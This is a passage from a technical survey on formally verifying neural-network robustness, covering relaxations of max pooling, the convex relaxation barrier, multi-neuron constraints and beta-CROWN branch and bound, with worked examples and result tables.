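In a tree, p and q have the same error from earlier levels, so averaging them doesn't reduce it, and each level adds another 1/2. In a chain, one of the two is an original input with no error, so each comparison halves the earlier error before adding 1/2. The constant terms therefore approach 1 but never exceed it. At the centre of the box, a tree over 64 inputs gives a bound of 3.5, a chain gives 1.5, and the constant direct bound is 1.

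Since only the lower lines have free slopes, alpha-CROWN can reduce this error only by narrowing the limits of the differences.

### The extra time

Every new ReLU needs its own lower and upper limits. For example, a 2 × 2 max-pooling layer that follows a ReLU layer with 32 feature maps of 24 × 24 values has 4,608 max nodes. A direct relaxation takes the limits of their inputs from the ReLUs, with almost no extra computation. The rewritten layer has 13,824 differences, and to keep the dependence between inputs, the verifier must run a backward pass for each difference that simple intervals leave unstable.

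Some passes also depend on the results of earlier ones. The bounds on p − x₃ depend on the relaxation inside p, so a chain needs three rounds to bound its three differences per pool. A tree needs two, because the two comparisons on its first level are independent. For large pools, the choice is therefore between the chain's tighter upper bound and the tree's fewer rounds.

Bai, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *CAPM*, avoid these passes. CAPM extends an earlier verifier for ReLU networks to max pooling by rewriting each pool as a chain. The chain starts from 0, which is safe because the pool's inputs are ReLU outputs and never negative. CAPM runs backward passes for the ReLU layers but computes the limits of each difference by subtracting ranges:

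lower limit = (lower limit of the new input) − (upper limit of the maximum so far),

upper limit = (upper limit of the new input) − (lower limit of the maximum so far).

The method bounds the running maximum with the interval rule for max, which avoids the inflated range of a converted network. But it loses the main advantage of rewriting, because subtracting ranges ignores what the inputs have in common. It also sets the slopes by a fixed rule instead of optimising them. In return, a pool of K inputs multiplies the earlier verifier's running time by at most a factor of order K.

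### How current tools treat max pooling

auto_LiRPA keeps max pooling as a node of its own. The README of auto_LiRPA dates optimised alpha-CROWN bounds for max pooling to 31 July 2021, in the same entry as those for ReLU, sigmoid and tanh. It doesn't say which parameters of the max-pooling bound the library optimises. On the lower side, weights for the inputs would be enough to cover everything that rewriting offers there. The documented bound options include five rules for the lower slope of a ReLU, but no setting for max pooling and none that converts it to ReLUs.

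alpha-beta-CROWN uses this library, so it has a max-pooling node too. Reports on how well it works differ. Bai and colleagues wrote in 2024 that auto_LiRPA provided functions for max pooling but could not run properly on such networks. They also found that branch and bound in alpha-beta-CROWN needed more than 13 gigabytes of graphics memory or more than five minutes per image. Xiao and colleagues did get it to run in their 2025 experiments, though with poor results on several networks.

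Luna's 2026 release does not support max, so a user would have to convert the network first. The conversion needs only selecting entries of an array, subtraction, ReLU and addition, all of which Luna supports in alpha-CROWN mode.

TorchLean, a neural-network library for the proof assistant Lean, relaxes max pooling more loosely than any of the planes. Its documentation, *Pooling operator bounds*, describes interval rules for max and average pooling, which its CROWN code uses for those layers. The interval bounds are constants, like DeepPoly's upper bound. The code starts its search for the largest value at −1,000 because its number type has no negative infinity. If every input could fall below −1,000, the computed lower bound might be too high and therefore unsound.

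Some tools, such as the 2021 verifier OSIP, convert each max-pooling layer into a sequence of linear and ReLU layers. Planet accepted max nodes directly as early as 2017. *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* converted max nodes for Reluplex and used selector variables for integer-programming solvers.

### Direct bounds and rewriting compared

Xiao and colleagues compared the two approaches in 2025. OSIP's code isn't public, so they followed its method to convert two MNIST networks and ran the converted networks in alpha-beta-CROWN and ERAN. They then ran the original networks in the same tools with Ti-Lin's bounds for max. The table shows the percentage of images certified. The samples appear to be 81 images for Conv_MaxPool and 20 for ConvNet_MaxPool.

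| Verifier | Network | ε | Rewritten as ReLUs | Ti-Lin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| alpha-beta-CROWN | Conv_MaxPool | 0.008 | 56.8 | 65.4 |
| alpha-beta-CROWN | Conv_MaxPool | 0.010 | 40.7 | 54.3 |
| alpha-beta-CROWN | ConvNet_MaxPool | 0.020 | 60.0 | 80.0 |
| alpha-beta-CROWN | ConvNet_MaxPool | 0.030 | 15.0 | 50.0 |
| ERAN | Conv_MaxPool | 0.006 | 24.7 | 69.1 |
| ERAN | Conv_MaxPool | 0.008 | 7.4 | 45.7 |
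| ERAN | ConvNet_MaxPool | 0.020 | 0.0 | 65.0 |

Ti-Lin outperformed alpha-beta-CROWN in all 12 settings that Xiao and colleagues tried, even though alpha-beta-CROWN can split the new ReLUs of a converted network into cases. They attribute this to depth, because their conversion turns a 2 × 2 pool into three linear and three ReLU layers, and the error builds up from layer to layer. A chain of comparisons has this depth, and they did not report results for a tree or for different orders of comparison.

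The losses were much smaller in alpha-beta-CROWN than in ERAN. Optimising slopes and splitting ReLUs probably helps alpha-beta-CROWN recover part of what the nesting loses, but the two tools differ in too many ways to be sure.

Ti-Lin was also faster, by a factor of up to 420.9 over all images. The largest ratio was on ConvNet_MaxPool at ε = 0.020, where the average time was 0.7 seconds with Ti-Lin and 294.6 seconds after conversion. Some of the other ratios may reflect unequal time limits. On Conv_MaxPool at ε = 0.008, the averages imply that a timeout lasted at most about 190 seconds with Ti-Lin, while the images left unproved after conversion took about 1,100 seconds each. On the certified images, Ti-Lin was 1.9 times as fast.

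Another experiment in the same paper suggests that rewriting max can certify more images than using alpha-beta-CROWN's built-in bound. With the built-in bound, the verifier certified 45.7% of the Conv_MaxPool images at ε = 2/255, or about 0.0078. On the converted network, it certified 56.8%, nine more images, at the slightly larger ε of 0.008. Ti-Lin's results in the two experiments differ by only one image, so the comparison seems fair. On ConvNet_MaxPool, however, the verifier certified 4.2% with the built-in bound at about 0.039 and none on the converted network at 0.040.

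Bai and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion about rewriting, but they compared it with weaker verifiers. They tested CAPM against DeepPoly and its older relative DeepZ, and against PRIMA, which relaxes several neurons together. In the setting they highlight, CAPM certified 98% of the images, PRIMA 76%, DeepPoly 73% and DeepZ 8%. They report that CAPM was up to 40 times as fast as PRIMA and 20 times as fast as DeepPoly. On their largest CIFAR-10 network, PRIMA took 6.5 days to check 100 images and DeepPoly took three. They also included alpha-beta-CROWN, but counted any image that needed branch and bound as not verified.

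CAPM was not compared with Ti-Lin or MaxLin. On the box with upper limits 3, 2 and 1, the best of the three orders gives upper bounds of 2.13 on m − x₁ and 1.6 on m − x₁ − x₂. These are tighter than DeepPoly's (3 and 3) but looser than Ti-Lin's (2 and 1), so CAPM's lead over DeepPoly is consistent with Ti-Lin's lead over rewriting.

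## Relaxing several neurons together, and what one-neuron relaxations cannot do

Optimised slopes, the planes for max and the rewriting into ReLUs all enclose each node separately. This limits how tight the final bound can be, whichever lines or planes the verifier picks. Exceeding that limit requires constraints that link several quantities, such as two neurons of the same layer, or a ReLU and the individual inputs of its weighted sum.

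### The convex relaxation barrier

Methods that relax one node at a time have a limit on how tight their bounds can be, which Salman and colleagues call the convex relaxation barrier. A verifier reaches this limit if it uses the tightest convex relaxation of every node and solves the resulting optimisation problem exactly, both for the output and for every intermediate bound. For an unstable ReLU, the tightest relaxation is the triangle between the two lower lines and the upper line. For a max node, it is the region between max itself and its concave envelope. The limit applies to CROWN and DeepPoly, which use only part of each triangle. It also applies to alpha-CROWN, which can give tighter bounds than a linear program whose intermediate bounds stay fixed, but not tighter than a verifier that also solves for those bounds exactly.

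Some researchers had tried to avoid relaxations by keeping the exact non-linear equations, attaching a multiplier to each, and searching for the multipliers that give the best bound. Salman and colleagues prove that this approach is limited by the same barrier. Their proof covers ReLU, sigmoid, tanh and max pooling with disjoint windows.

The windows must be disjoint because nodes that share inputs can constrain each other. Let a and b lie in [0, 1], and let one node compute their maximum M and another their minimum m. The sum M + m always equals a + b. At a = b = 0.5, however, the separate relaxations allow any M from 0.5 to 1 and any m from 0 to 0.5, so the sum can be anything from 0.5 to 1.5. A joint relaxation of the two nodes includes the equation M + m = a + b, which removes this error.

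To find out how much the barrier matters in practice, Salman and colleagues computed it for ReLU networks on a cluster of 1,000 machines, using more than 22 years of processor time. They measured the robust error, the share of test images that the network misclassifies after some permitted change. An attack gives a lower limit on this share and a verifier gives an upper limit. The table shows percentages for MNIST networks with two hidden layers of 100 neurons:

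| Training | ε | Attack | Exact solver | Barrier | Fast one-neuron bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.03 | 20.37 | 20.43 to 48.67 | 65.70 | 75.85 |
| Against attacks | 0.03 | 4.17 | 4.18 to 5.78 | 10.04 | 13.40 |
| Against attacks | 0.10 | 15.86 | 16.25 to 34.37 | 61.59 | 71.34 |
| With a linear relaxation | 0.10 | 13.39 | 14.45 | 17.24 | 18.32 |

The exact solver gives a range where it reached its one-hour time limit on some images. In the second row, the true robust error is at most 5.78%, but one-neuron relaxations can't prove it to be below 10.04%. So at least 4% of the test images are robust, but no one-neuron relaxation can prove it. The gap is smaller in the last row because that network's training favoured weights for which the relaxation is tight.

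### Max as a test case

The barrier applies to a given network, but many networks compute the same function, and some are easier to bound than others. This raises the question of whether any arrangement of ReLUs computes max in a way that a simple relaxation can bound exactly, meaning that for every box of inputs, the computed limits are the true minimum and maximum of the output.

No such arrangement exists for interval arithmetic. In *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks*, Mirman, Baader and Vechev (2021) prove that if a ReLU network gives the same output at two different points, then the interval bounds for some box strictly inside the smallest box around those points include that output.

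Their main example is a classifier on the number line, with −2 and 2 in one class and 0 in the other. If the classifier is robust right up to the halfway points, its output is 0 at −1 and 1 and positive in between. By the theorem, the bounds that interval arithmetic computes for some interval strictly inside [−1, 1] still include 0. Interval arithmetic therefore cannot prove this robustness in full for a ReLU network of any size. For networks with one hidden layer, it fails even when the proof needs to cover only part of the distance to the halfway points. For example, it cannot prove robustness within 0.5 of each point when nine or more points are spaced 2 apart and alternate between the classes.

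The theorem also applies to max, because max equals 1 at both (1, 0) and (0, 1). The smallest box containing these two points is the unit square. So for any ReLU network that computes max, some box strictly inside the square gets an upper bound of at least 1, although max is below 1 everywhere in that box.

Baader, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations*, ask the same question about tighter relaxations. For continuous piecewise linear functions of one variable, the answer depends on the relaxation. The table shows whether every function of a given kind has some ReLU network that the relaxation bounds exactly:

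| Relaxation | Monotone functions | Convex functions | All functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | yes | no | no |
| DeepPoly with one fixed lower slope | yes | yes | open |
| Triangle | yes | yes | open |
| All ReLUs of a layer jointly | yes | yes | yes |

Baader and colleagues prove that even the triangle relaxation does not give exact bounds for any finite ReLU network computing the two-variable function max(x, y). This is surprising because max is convex and monotone, so its range over a box can be found easily from its values at two corners.

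The proof zooms in on the diagonal x = y. A finite network divides the plane into finitely many linear regions, so somewhere on the diagonal there is a small neighbourhood in which every ReLU is either stable or switches exactly at x = y. Within it, a sum of such ReLUs can be replaced by a single term in x − y plus a single ReLU(x − y), and this never loosens the triangle bounds. The same holds for a ReLU applied to such a sum. Repeating these replacements removes one layer after another, until only

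b + w₁x + w₂y + αReLU(x − y)

is left. The only function of this form that equals max is y + ReLU(x − y). After rescaling the neighbourhood to the unit square, x − y lies in [−1, 1], and the triangle's upper line gives

max(x, y) ≤ y + (x − y + 1)/2 = (x + y + 1)/2.

This is 1.5 at x = y = 1, but the true maximum is 1, so the original network can't have had exact bounds either.

The theorem rules out exact bounds, but the error can still be small. In the last calculation, the error on a square of side s is s/2, so it shrinks with the square. Baader and colleagues also cite an earlier result that for any continuous function and any tolerance, some ReLU network approximates the function and has interval bounds within that tolerance. The theorem also does not apply to a verifier that keeps max as a separate node. The interval rule for a max node is exact on every box, so the loss comes from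 rewriting max with ReLUs.

### Relaxing a whole layer

The ReLU in y + ReLU(x − y) has an inexact bound because the triangle ignores how x − y relates to y. Mao, Zhang and Vechev (2024), in *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification*, show that keeping this relation is enough. Write a = x − y and b = y. For x and y in [0, 1], the possible pairs (a, b) satisfy −b ≤ a ≤ 1 − b. The tightest convex relaxation of c = ReLU(a) over this region has two upper bounds:

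c ≤ 1 − b and c ≤ a + b.

Adding b to both sides of the first inequality gives max(x, y) ≤ 1, the exact upper limit. Adding b to both sides of the second gives max(x, y) ≤ x + y. These two bounds are the faces of the concave envelope of max. Nesting this construction gives exact limits for the maximum of any number of inputs in [0, 1].

The improvement in this example comes from including b, which passes through a stable neuron. It can't come from relaxing several unstable neurons together, because only one ReLU is unstable. Mao and colleagues point out that k-ReLU, which groups only unstable neurons, falls back to the triangle relaxation here and gives 1.5.

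Even the tightest joint relaxation of every layer is not exact for all networks. Mao and colleagues give an example with inputs x₁ and x₂ in [−1, 1] and two ReLUs:

u₁ = ReLU(−x₁ − 1.5x₂ − 0.5), u₂ = ReLU(−x₁ + 1.5x₂ − 0.5).

When both ReLUs are positive, u₁ + u₂ = −2x₁ − 1, which is at most 1. Either ReLU can reach 2, but only when the other is 0. The network can therefore produce (2, 0) and (0, 2), but not their midpoint (1, 1). A convex relaxation that contains the two end points must also contain the midpoint. If the next layers compute |u₁ − 1| + |u₂ − 1|, the true minimum is 1, but the relaxation allows 0. Scaling up the output weights makes this error arbitrarily large.

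Relaxing several consecutive layers together doesn't remove the problem if each relaxation can cover only a fixed fraction of the network, even 99%. With enough identity layers inserted between u₁, u₂ and the rest of the network, no single relaxation covers both parts. Only a joint relaxation of all layers is always exact, and computing it is as hard as the original problem. Mao and colleagues call this limitation a universal convex barrier. They also formalised their proofs in the proof assistant Lean.

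Unlike the triangle relaxation, the joint relaxation of a layer can always be made exact if we may rewrite the network. The rewrite appends a few ReLUs that clip the output to its true minimum and maximum. A verifier would need to know that minimum and maximum already to build these ReLUs, so the result shows what such relaxations can express but doesn't give a practical algorithm.

### A ReLU together with its weighted sum

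A much cheaper way past the barrier still treats one ReLU at a time, but as a function of all the inputs to its weighted sum. Tjandraatmadja and colleagues found every inequality of the tightest convex relaxation of

y = ReLU(w·x + b), with each xᵢ between Lᵢ and Uᵢ.

Assume that all weights are positive. (For a negative weight, the two limits of that input swap places.) For any set I of inputs, let ℓ(I) be the value of w·x + b when the inputs in I are at their lower limits and all others are at their upper limits. Adding an input to I lowers this value. Take a set I with ℓ(I) ≥ 0 and another input h for which adding h to I makes the value negative. Then

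y ≤ Σ wᵢ(xᵢ − Lᵢ) + ℓ(I)·(x_h − L_h)/(U_h − L_h), where the sum runs over I.

ReLU is convex, so checking the corners of the box is enough to show that this is sound. If x_h is at its upper limit, the weighted sum exceeds ℓ(I) by at most the terms in the sum, and the last term equals ℓ(I). If x_h is at its lower limit, the last term is 0, but the weighted sum starts from a negative value instead of ℓ(I).

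For ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 1.5) with inputs in [0, 1], ℓ is 1.5 for the empty set, 0.5 for any single input and −0.5 for any pair. This gives six inequalities, y ≤ xᵢ + 0.5x_h, one for each ordered pair of inputs. With 100 inputs there can be about 5 × 10³⁰ inequalities, too many to list.

The verifier only needs the inequality that is lowest at a particular point, and sorting finds it. It orders the inputs by how far each lies above its lower limit, as a fraction of its range, and adds them to I in this order until ℓ would become negative. The input that would make it negative is h. At the point (0.9, 0.2, 0.4), the order is x₂, x₃, x₁. Adding x₂ leaves ℓ at 0.5 and adding x₃ would make it −0.5, so

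y ≤ x₂ + 0.5x₃ = 0.4.

The usual upper line gives 0.75 there, but the true value is 0. Sorting n inputs takes O(n log n) time, and a refined version takes O(n) time.

FastC2V, the propagation method of Tjandraatmadja and colleagues, uses this search to replace upper lines. It starts with a backward pass, which yields a bound and the input at which the final linear function reaches it. A forward pass then computes the values of the hidden neurons at that input, using the lines that the backward pass selected. At each ReLU, the method searches for the inequality that these values violate most and makes it the new upper bound. It then runs another backward pass with the new bounds and keeps the better result. Their other method, OptC2V, adds the violated inequalities to a linear program and solves it again.

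They tested both on the first 1,000 test images of each data set, leaving out misclassified ones. The table shows how many images each method verified on five of the seven networks. In the first two column headings, 6 × 100 means six layers of 100 neurons.

| Method | MNIST 6 × 100 | MNIST 9 × 200 | MNIST ConvSmall | MNIST ConvBig | CIFAR-10 ConvSmall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepPoly | 160 | 259 | 162 | 652 | 359 |
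| FastC2V | 279 | 392 | 274 | 691 | 390 |
| Linear program with triangles | 201 | 307 | 242 | 743 | 373 |
| OptC2V | 429 | 528 | 436 | 771 | 398 |
| kPoly (groups of ReLUs) | 441 | 506 | 347 | 736 | 399 |
| No attack found | 842 | 911 | 746 | 831 | 482 |

The linear program with triangles reaches the barrier for one-neuron relaxations, because it also computes every intermediate bound. FastC2V verified more images than this linear program on six of the seven networks, with a single round of replacements. On the 6 × 100 network, FastC2V took 8.7 seconds per image, compared with 0.7 for DeepPoly, 50.5 for the linear program and 136.7 for OptC2V. All the methods verified far fewer images than withstood attack, except on ConvBig, a network trained for verification.

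The inequalities cover only ReLU, but they also recover much of the tightness lost by rewriting max(x₁, x₂) as x₂ + ReLU(x₁ − x₂). For inputs in [0, 1], they bound ReLU(x₁ − x₂) above by x₁ and 1 − x₂. Adding x₂ gives x₁ + x₂ and 1, the two faces of the concave envelope of max. The same method gives the envelope for any two input ranges, because adding a linear function to ReLU(x₁ − x₂) adds the same function to its envelope.

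In longer chains of comparisons, the order affects how tight the bound is. For the earlier box, with lower limits 0 and upper limits 3, 2 and 1, comparing x₁ with x₂ first gives a best upper bound of 2.67 at the centre, slightly below the 2.75 from ordinary ReLU lines. If x₁ is left until last, the final comparison is between x₁ and a number p that is at most 2. One upper bound on their maximum is then 2 + x₁/3, which is MaxLin's plane and equals 2.5 at the centre. This bound doesn't contain p, so errors from the earlier comparison can't affect it.

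### Formulations for a max of several linear functions

Anderson and colleagues derived tight constraints for max itself, including the case where each candidate is a linear function wᵏ·x + bᵏ of shared inputs. Their setting is mixed-integer programming, which again gives each candidate a 0-or-1 selector δₖ. For any vector α, the maximum y satisfies

y ≤ α·x + Σ δₖ · max over x′ in the box of ((wᵏ − α)·x′ + bᵏ).

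If δₖ = 1, then y = wᵏ·x + bᵏ, which equals α·x + (wᵏ − α)·x + bᵏ. The inequality holds because the inner maximum is at least (wᵏ − α)·x + bᵏ.

Different vectors α give different faces. For a max node whose inputs lie in [0, 1], α = 0 gives y ≤ 1, and a vector of ones gives y ≤ x₁ + … + xₖ. When all inputs are 0, the second inequality forces y to be 0, even if the selectors are fractions. The simpler encoding in *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* allows y to be as high as 0.75 there for a pool of four. When the inequalities for all vectors α are included, the linear program with fractional selectors is as tight as the concave envelope over the box.

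For a single ReLU, this approach needs one extra variable and is exactly as tight as the family of inequalities without selectors. Tjandraatmadja and colleagues prefer their own version because it isn't clear how a backward pass could use the extra variable.

### Small groups of neurons

kPoly and its successors relax a few neurons of a layer together. For k ReLUs, they consider the k arguments and the k outputs jointly, and compute linear constraints that hold for all possible combinations.

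The ReLUs h₁ = ReLU(s + 0.5) and h₂ = ReLU(s) from the CROWN section form such a group. Separate triangles allow h₁ − h₂ to be as low as −0.75. The verifier can also bound the difference between the two arguments, which is always 0.5. With that bound, a joint relaxation includes the exact constraints 0 ≤ h₁ − h₂ ≤ 0.5.

Relaxing neurons together helps only if the verifier knows some link between their arguments. If two arguments can take any pair of values in a box, the tightest joint relaxation is the combination of the separate triangles. The same is true of max nodes with disjoint windows. The verifier must therefore bound more than each argument's range, for instance the arguments' sums and differences as well. With coefficients of −1, 0 or 1, three arguments have 26 nonzero linear combinations.

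The verifier must also decide which neurons to group. A layer with 1,000 unstable ReLUs has about 166 million possible groups of three, so the verifier can use only a small fraction of them. For each group of k neurons, it must compute the convex hull of a set in 2k dimensions, which is the smallest convex set containing that set. k-ReLU computes the hull exactly, which, according to *PRIMA* (2021), severely limits the number and size of the groups. Tjandraatmadja and colleagues quote running times of 40 seconds to 8 minutes per image for kPoly.

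PRIMA breaks each hull problem into lower-dimensional ones and solves them with a fast approximate method. The result remains sound as long as the approximate hull contains the exact one. PRIMA handles ReLU, tanh, sigmoid and max pooling. MN-BaB uses such group constraints inside branch and bound.

Groups of max nodes are harder to relax together than groups of ReLUs of the same size. Three ReLUs have six dimensions and up to eight combinations of linear pieces. Three 2 × 2 pools have 15 dimensions (12 inputs and three outputs) and up to 64 combinations. Even for a single pool, accounting for how its inputs are related can give a tighter relaxation.

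### Adding constraints to the backward pass

A linear program can include any number of extra constraints, but CROWN's backward pass seems to have no place for them. GCP-CROWN, a 2022 extension of the method, adds them through multipliers. Suppose that g·v ≤ d is a sound constraint on the network, where v can contain inputs, ReLU arguments and outputs from any layers. For any multiplier β ≥ 0,

f(x) ≥ f(x) + β(g·v − d),

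because the added term is never positive. A lower bound on the right-hand side is therefore also a lower bound on f. When the backward pass reaches a value vᵢ, it adds βgᵢ to the coefficient of vᵢ before it chooses a line or plane, and it subtracts βd from the constant. At β = 0 the result is the ordinary alpha-CROWN bound. Gradient ascent can optimise β together with the slopes.

For an upper bound, the signs reverse. Take the rewritten maximum m = x₂ + c, with c = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and both inputs in [0, 1]. The usual lines give m ≤ 1.5. Adding the constraint c + x₂ ≤ 1 gives

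m ≤ x₂ + c + β(1 − c − x₂) = (1 − β)(x₂ + c) + β.

For β up to 1, the bound is 1.5(1 − β) + β = 1.5 − 0.5β. It falls to the exact value of 1 at β = 1.

The same method lets a backward pass use several faces of a max node's envelope. In the example with a = x and b = x − 0.5, we can use MaxLin's plane as the relaxation and add the other face as a constraint with multiplier β = 0.5. This gives a bound of −0.25, the same as averaging the two planes. Beta-CROWN also uses multipliers this way for split conditions in branch and bound, which are linear constraints too.

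GCP-CROWN also accepts constraints on the indicator δ of a ReLU, which is 1 if the ReLU is active and 0 if not. An unstable ReLU with output h and argument z satisfies

h ≤ uδ and h ≤ z − l(1 − δ).

With a suitable weighting of these two inequalities, δ drops out and leaves the usual upper line. Suppose a constraint contains qδ, and h has the coefficient −r in the backward pass, with r > 0. The weighting must then also cancel the term βqδ, which changes the slope of the upper line from u/(u − l) to

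(u − βq/r)/(u − l), limited to values between 0 and 1.

The upper line, which is fixed in alpha-CROWN, so also becomes adjustable, and the other terms of the constraint compensate for the change.

The constraints used in GCP-CROWN, called cutting planes, came from CPLEX, a commercial mixed-integer programming solver that generates them while searching for a solution. In a case study on 270 properties of CIFAR-10 networks, alpha-CROWN alone left 39 undecided. For these, CPLEX produced 65,647 cutting planes, between 318 and 4,162 per property. All contained at least one ReLU indicator, and 99.5% linked variables from different layers, which single-layer relaxations can't do.

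Before any splitting, alpha-CROWN's average lower bound on the 39 properties was −2.54. The cutting planes raised the bounds by 0.04 to 1.54, with an average of 0.51. This was enough to prove four of the 39 properties without branch and bound.

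## Splitting the problem at an undecided node

Tighter relaxations of single nodes or groups of nodes still leave some properties undecided. Branch and bound works on these by dividing the problem into cases with fewer nodes to relax. In a ReLU network, the verifier picks an unstable ReLU with argument z and creates two subproblems, one adding the condition z ≥ 0 and the other z ≤ 0. The ReLU equals z in the first and 0 in the second, so it no longer needs a relaxation. The verifier bounds both subproblems, drops any whose lower bound is above 0, and splits another ReLU in the rest.

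The property is proved once no subproblem is left, because every permitted input belongs to at least one case. If the verifier stops earlier, the lowest bound among the remaining subproblems is still a sound bound for the whole problem. Splitting all n unstable ReLUs can produce 2ⁿ cases, so the method is practical only if most branches end early.

### A single split on the small network

Consider again y = h₁ − h₂, with h₁ = ReLU(s + 0.5), h₂ = ReLU(s) and s = x₁ + x₂ between −2 and 2. The best slopes give y ≥ −0.75, although the true minimum is 0. Splitting h₂ on the sign of s gives two cases:

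- If s ≥ 0, then h₂ = s. With slope α = 1 in the lower line of h₁, y ≥ (s + 0.5) − s = 0.5.
- If s ≤ 0, then h₂ = 0. With α = 0, y ≥ 0.

The lower of these two bounds is 0, so one split closes the whole gap. The split removes the upper line of h₂, which caused the error, and lets each case use its own slope for h₁.

Splitting h₁ instead works less well. If s + 0.5 ≥ 0, then h₁ = s + 0.5, but we still have to replace h₂ with its upper line, 0.5s + 1. This gives y ≥ 0.5s − 0.5, which falls to −1.5 at s = −2. If s + 0.5 ≤ 0, then h₁ = 0 and y ≥ −0.5s − 1, which falls to −2 at s = 2. Both bounds are worse than the −0.75 from before the split, because each minimum occurs at a value of s outside its case.

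### How beta-CROWN uses the split condition

CROWN's concretization minimises over the whole input region and does not apply the condition that defines the case. Beta-CROWN adds this condition to the backward pass with a multiplier β ≥ 0, in the same way that GCP-CROWN adds cutting planes. The added term is −βz if the case requires z ≥ 0 and +βz if it requires z ≤ 0, so it is never positive within the case.

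For the case s + 0.5 ≥ 0, this gives

y ≥ 0.5s − 0.5 − β(s + 0.5) = (0.5 − β)s − 0.5 − 0.5β.

At β = 0.5, the terms in s cancel, and the bound rises from −1.5 to −0.75. In the other case, β = 0.5 raises the bound from −2 to −0.75.

For a whole layer, CROWN multiplies its row of coefficients a by the diagonal matrix D of chosen slopes, and beta-CROWN uses aD + βS instead. Here β is the row of multipliers, and S is a diagonal matrix with −1 for each neuron split to z ≥ 0, +1 for each neuron split to z ≤ 0, and 0 for the others. Once the pass reaches the input, the bound derived by Wang and colleagues has the form

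min f(x) over the case ≥ max over β ≥ 0 of ( min over x in C of (a + Pβ)·x + q·β + c ),

where a and c now stand for the coefficients and constant that CROWN would produce, and P and q collect the contributions of the multipliers. Gradient ascent adjusts β together with the slopes α, as in alpha-CROWN, and resets any negative multiplier to 0.

Earlier verifiers solved a linear program for each case, with the split conditions as constraints. Wang and colleagues prove that beta-CROWN reaches the same optimum when α and β are at their best values and the intermediate bounds are fixed, because the multipliers are the program's dual variables. Beta-CROWN is faster because all subproblems share the network's weights and differ only in their limits, slopes, split signs and multipliers, so a graphics processor can handle many of them in one batch of matrix multiplications. Linear-programming solvers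 are hard to parallelise this way.

Wang and colleagues measured the effect on 300 properties of three CIFAR-10 networks, with a limit of one hour per property. The table gives the average time and, in brackets, the share of properties that timed out. BaBSR and FSB are two rules for choosing which ReLU to split next. BaBSR quickly estimates how much each split would improve the bound, and FSB tests BaBSR's best candidates with bound propagation.

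| Network | Linear programs, BaBSR | Beta-CROWN, BaBSR | Beta-CROWN, FSB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 2,368 s (36%) | 226 s (6%) | 118 s (3%) |
| Wide | 2,871 s (49%) | 118 s (3%) | 78 s (2%) |
| Deep | 2,751 s (39%) | 6.1 s (0%) | 5.7 s (0%) |

On the Base network, the linear-programming verifier explored an average of 1,021 branches per property, while beta-CROWN with the same rule explored about 510,000 in a tenth of the time. The linear-programming figures come from an earlier paper, so some of the difference may be due to hardware.

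Splitting also did better than the joint relaxations. On the MNIST network ConvSmall, beta-CROWN certified 72.7% of 1,000 images in an average of 7 seconds. PRIMA certified 59.8% in 42 seconds, and OptC2V certified 43.6% in 55 seconds. Attacks showed that no verifier could exceed 73.2%.

The multipliers also make the method complete. Suppose the verifier has split both ReLUs of the small network and reaches the case s + 0.5 ≤ 0 and s ≥ 0, which no input satisfies. Without multipliers, y = −s and the bound is −2. Since no unstable ReLU is left to split, the verifier would be stuck. Beta-CROWN gives

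y ≥ −s + β₁(s + 0.5) − β₂s.

With β₁ = 1 + β₂, the terms in s cancel and the bound is 0.5(1 + β₂), which grows without limit as β₂ increases. When a case's bound can grow without limit, the case is empty.

The split conditions could also tighten the intermediate bounds. If the verifier recomputed the bounds on h₂ after splitting h₁, they would become [−0.5, 2] in one case and [−2, −0.5] in the other, and both cases would give y ≥ 0. But giving every neuron its own slopes and multipliers takes on the order of L²d² variables for L layers of d neurons. Wang and colleagues therefore share them within each layer, which reduces the number to order L²d. During branch and bound, their verifier also saves time by updating only the bounds of the neurons it has split. The choice of neuron then matters more, since splitting h₁ doesn't help and splitting h₂ solves the problem.

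### Splitting a max node by winner

If k inputs of a max node can still be the largest, the verifier can create k subproblems, one for each candidate. In the subproblem where xᵢ is the largest, the node's output m equals xᵢ, and the inputs must satisfy xᵢ ≥ xⱼ for each of the other k − 1 candidates.

The node is then exact on both sides of the split, and the split can make other nodes exact too. For example, if one node computes the maximum of a and b and another computes their minimum, a single split on a ≥ b makes both exact.

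The drawback is that each condition compares two nodes, so it may not narrow the range of either. For a ReLU, the condition z ≥ 0 raises the lower limit of z to 0, but for x₁ and x₂ in [0, 1], the condition x₁ ≥ x₂ changes neither range. Ranges that differ may shrink. For example, if x₁, x₂ and x₃ have lower limits of 0 and upper limits of 3, 2 and 1, then x₁ and x₂ are at most 1 when x₃ is the largest, and x₁ is at most 2 when x₂ is the largest. No range changes when x₁ is the largest.

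To use the rest of the information, the backward pass needs a multiplier β for each comparison. For the condition xᵢ ≥ xⱼ, it subtracts β(xᵢ − xⱼ), which lowers the coefficient of xᵢ by β and raises that of xⱼ by β. For example, if the pass has reached x₁ − x₂ with both inputs in [0, 1], the lower bound is −1 without the condition x₁ ≥ x₂, and 0 with the condition and β = 1. Beta-CROWN as published handles only conditions on single neurons, but GCP-CROWN handles more general constraints, including these comparisons.

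Marabou, the complete verifier that Ostrovsky and colleagues used, treats max as a piecewise linear constraint. According to their general description, a verifier splits such a constraint by assuming that the function is in one of its linear phases, searching for a counterexample, and backtracking if there is none. The phases of a max constraint are its possible winners, so this amounts to splitting by winner. A linear program already contains m ≥ xⱼ for every input, so adding m = xᵢ enforces all k − 1 comparisons xᵢ ≥ xⱼ.

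Case splitting is often the slowest part of such a search. CNN-ABS saves time by running Marabou on a smaller network that over-approximates the original. It restores removed neurons only when the smaller network produces a false counterexample. The method cut the average running time by 15.7% and increased the number of solvable queries by 13%.

### Splitting the ReLUs of a rewritten max

Rewriting max as ReLUs makes each comparison the input to a single ReLU, so beta-CROWN applies unchanged. With two inputs, the sign of a − b determines the winner, so splitting on that sign gives the same two cases as splitting by winner.

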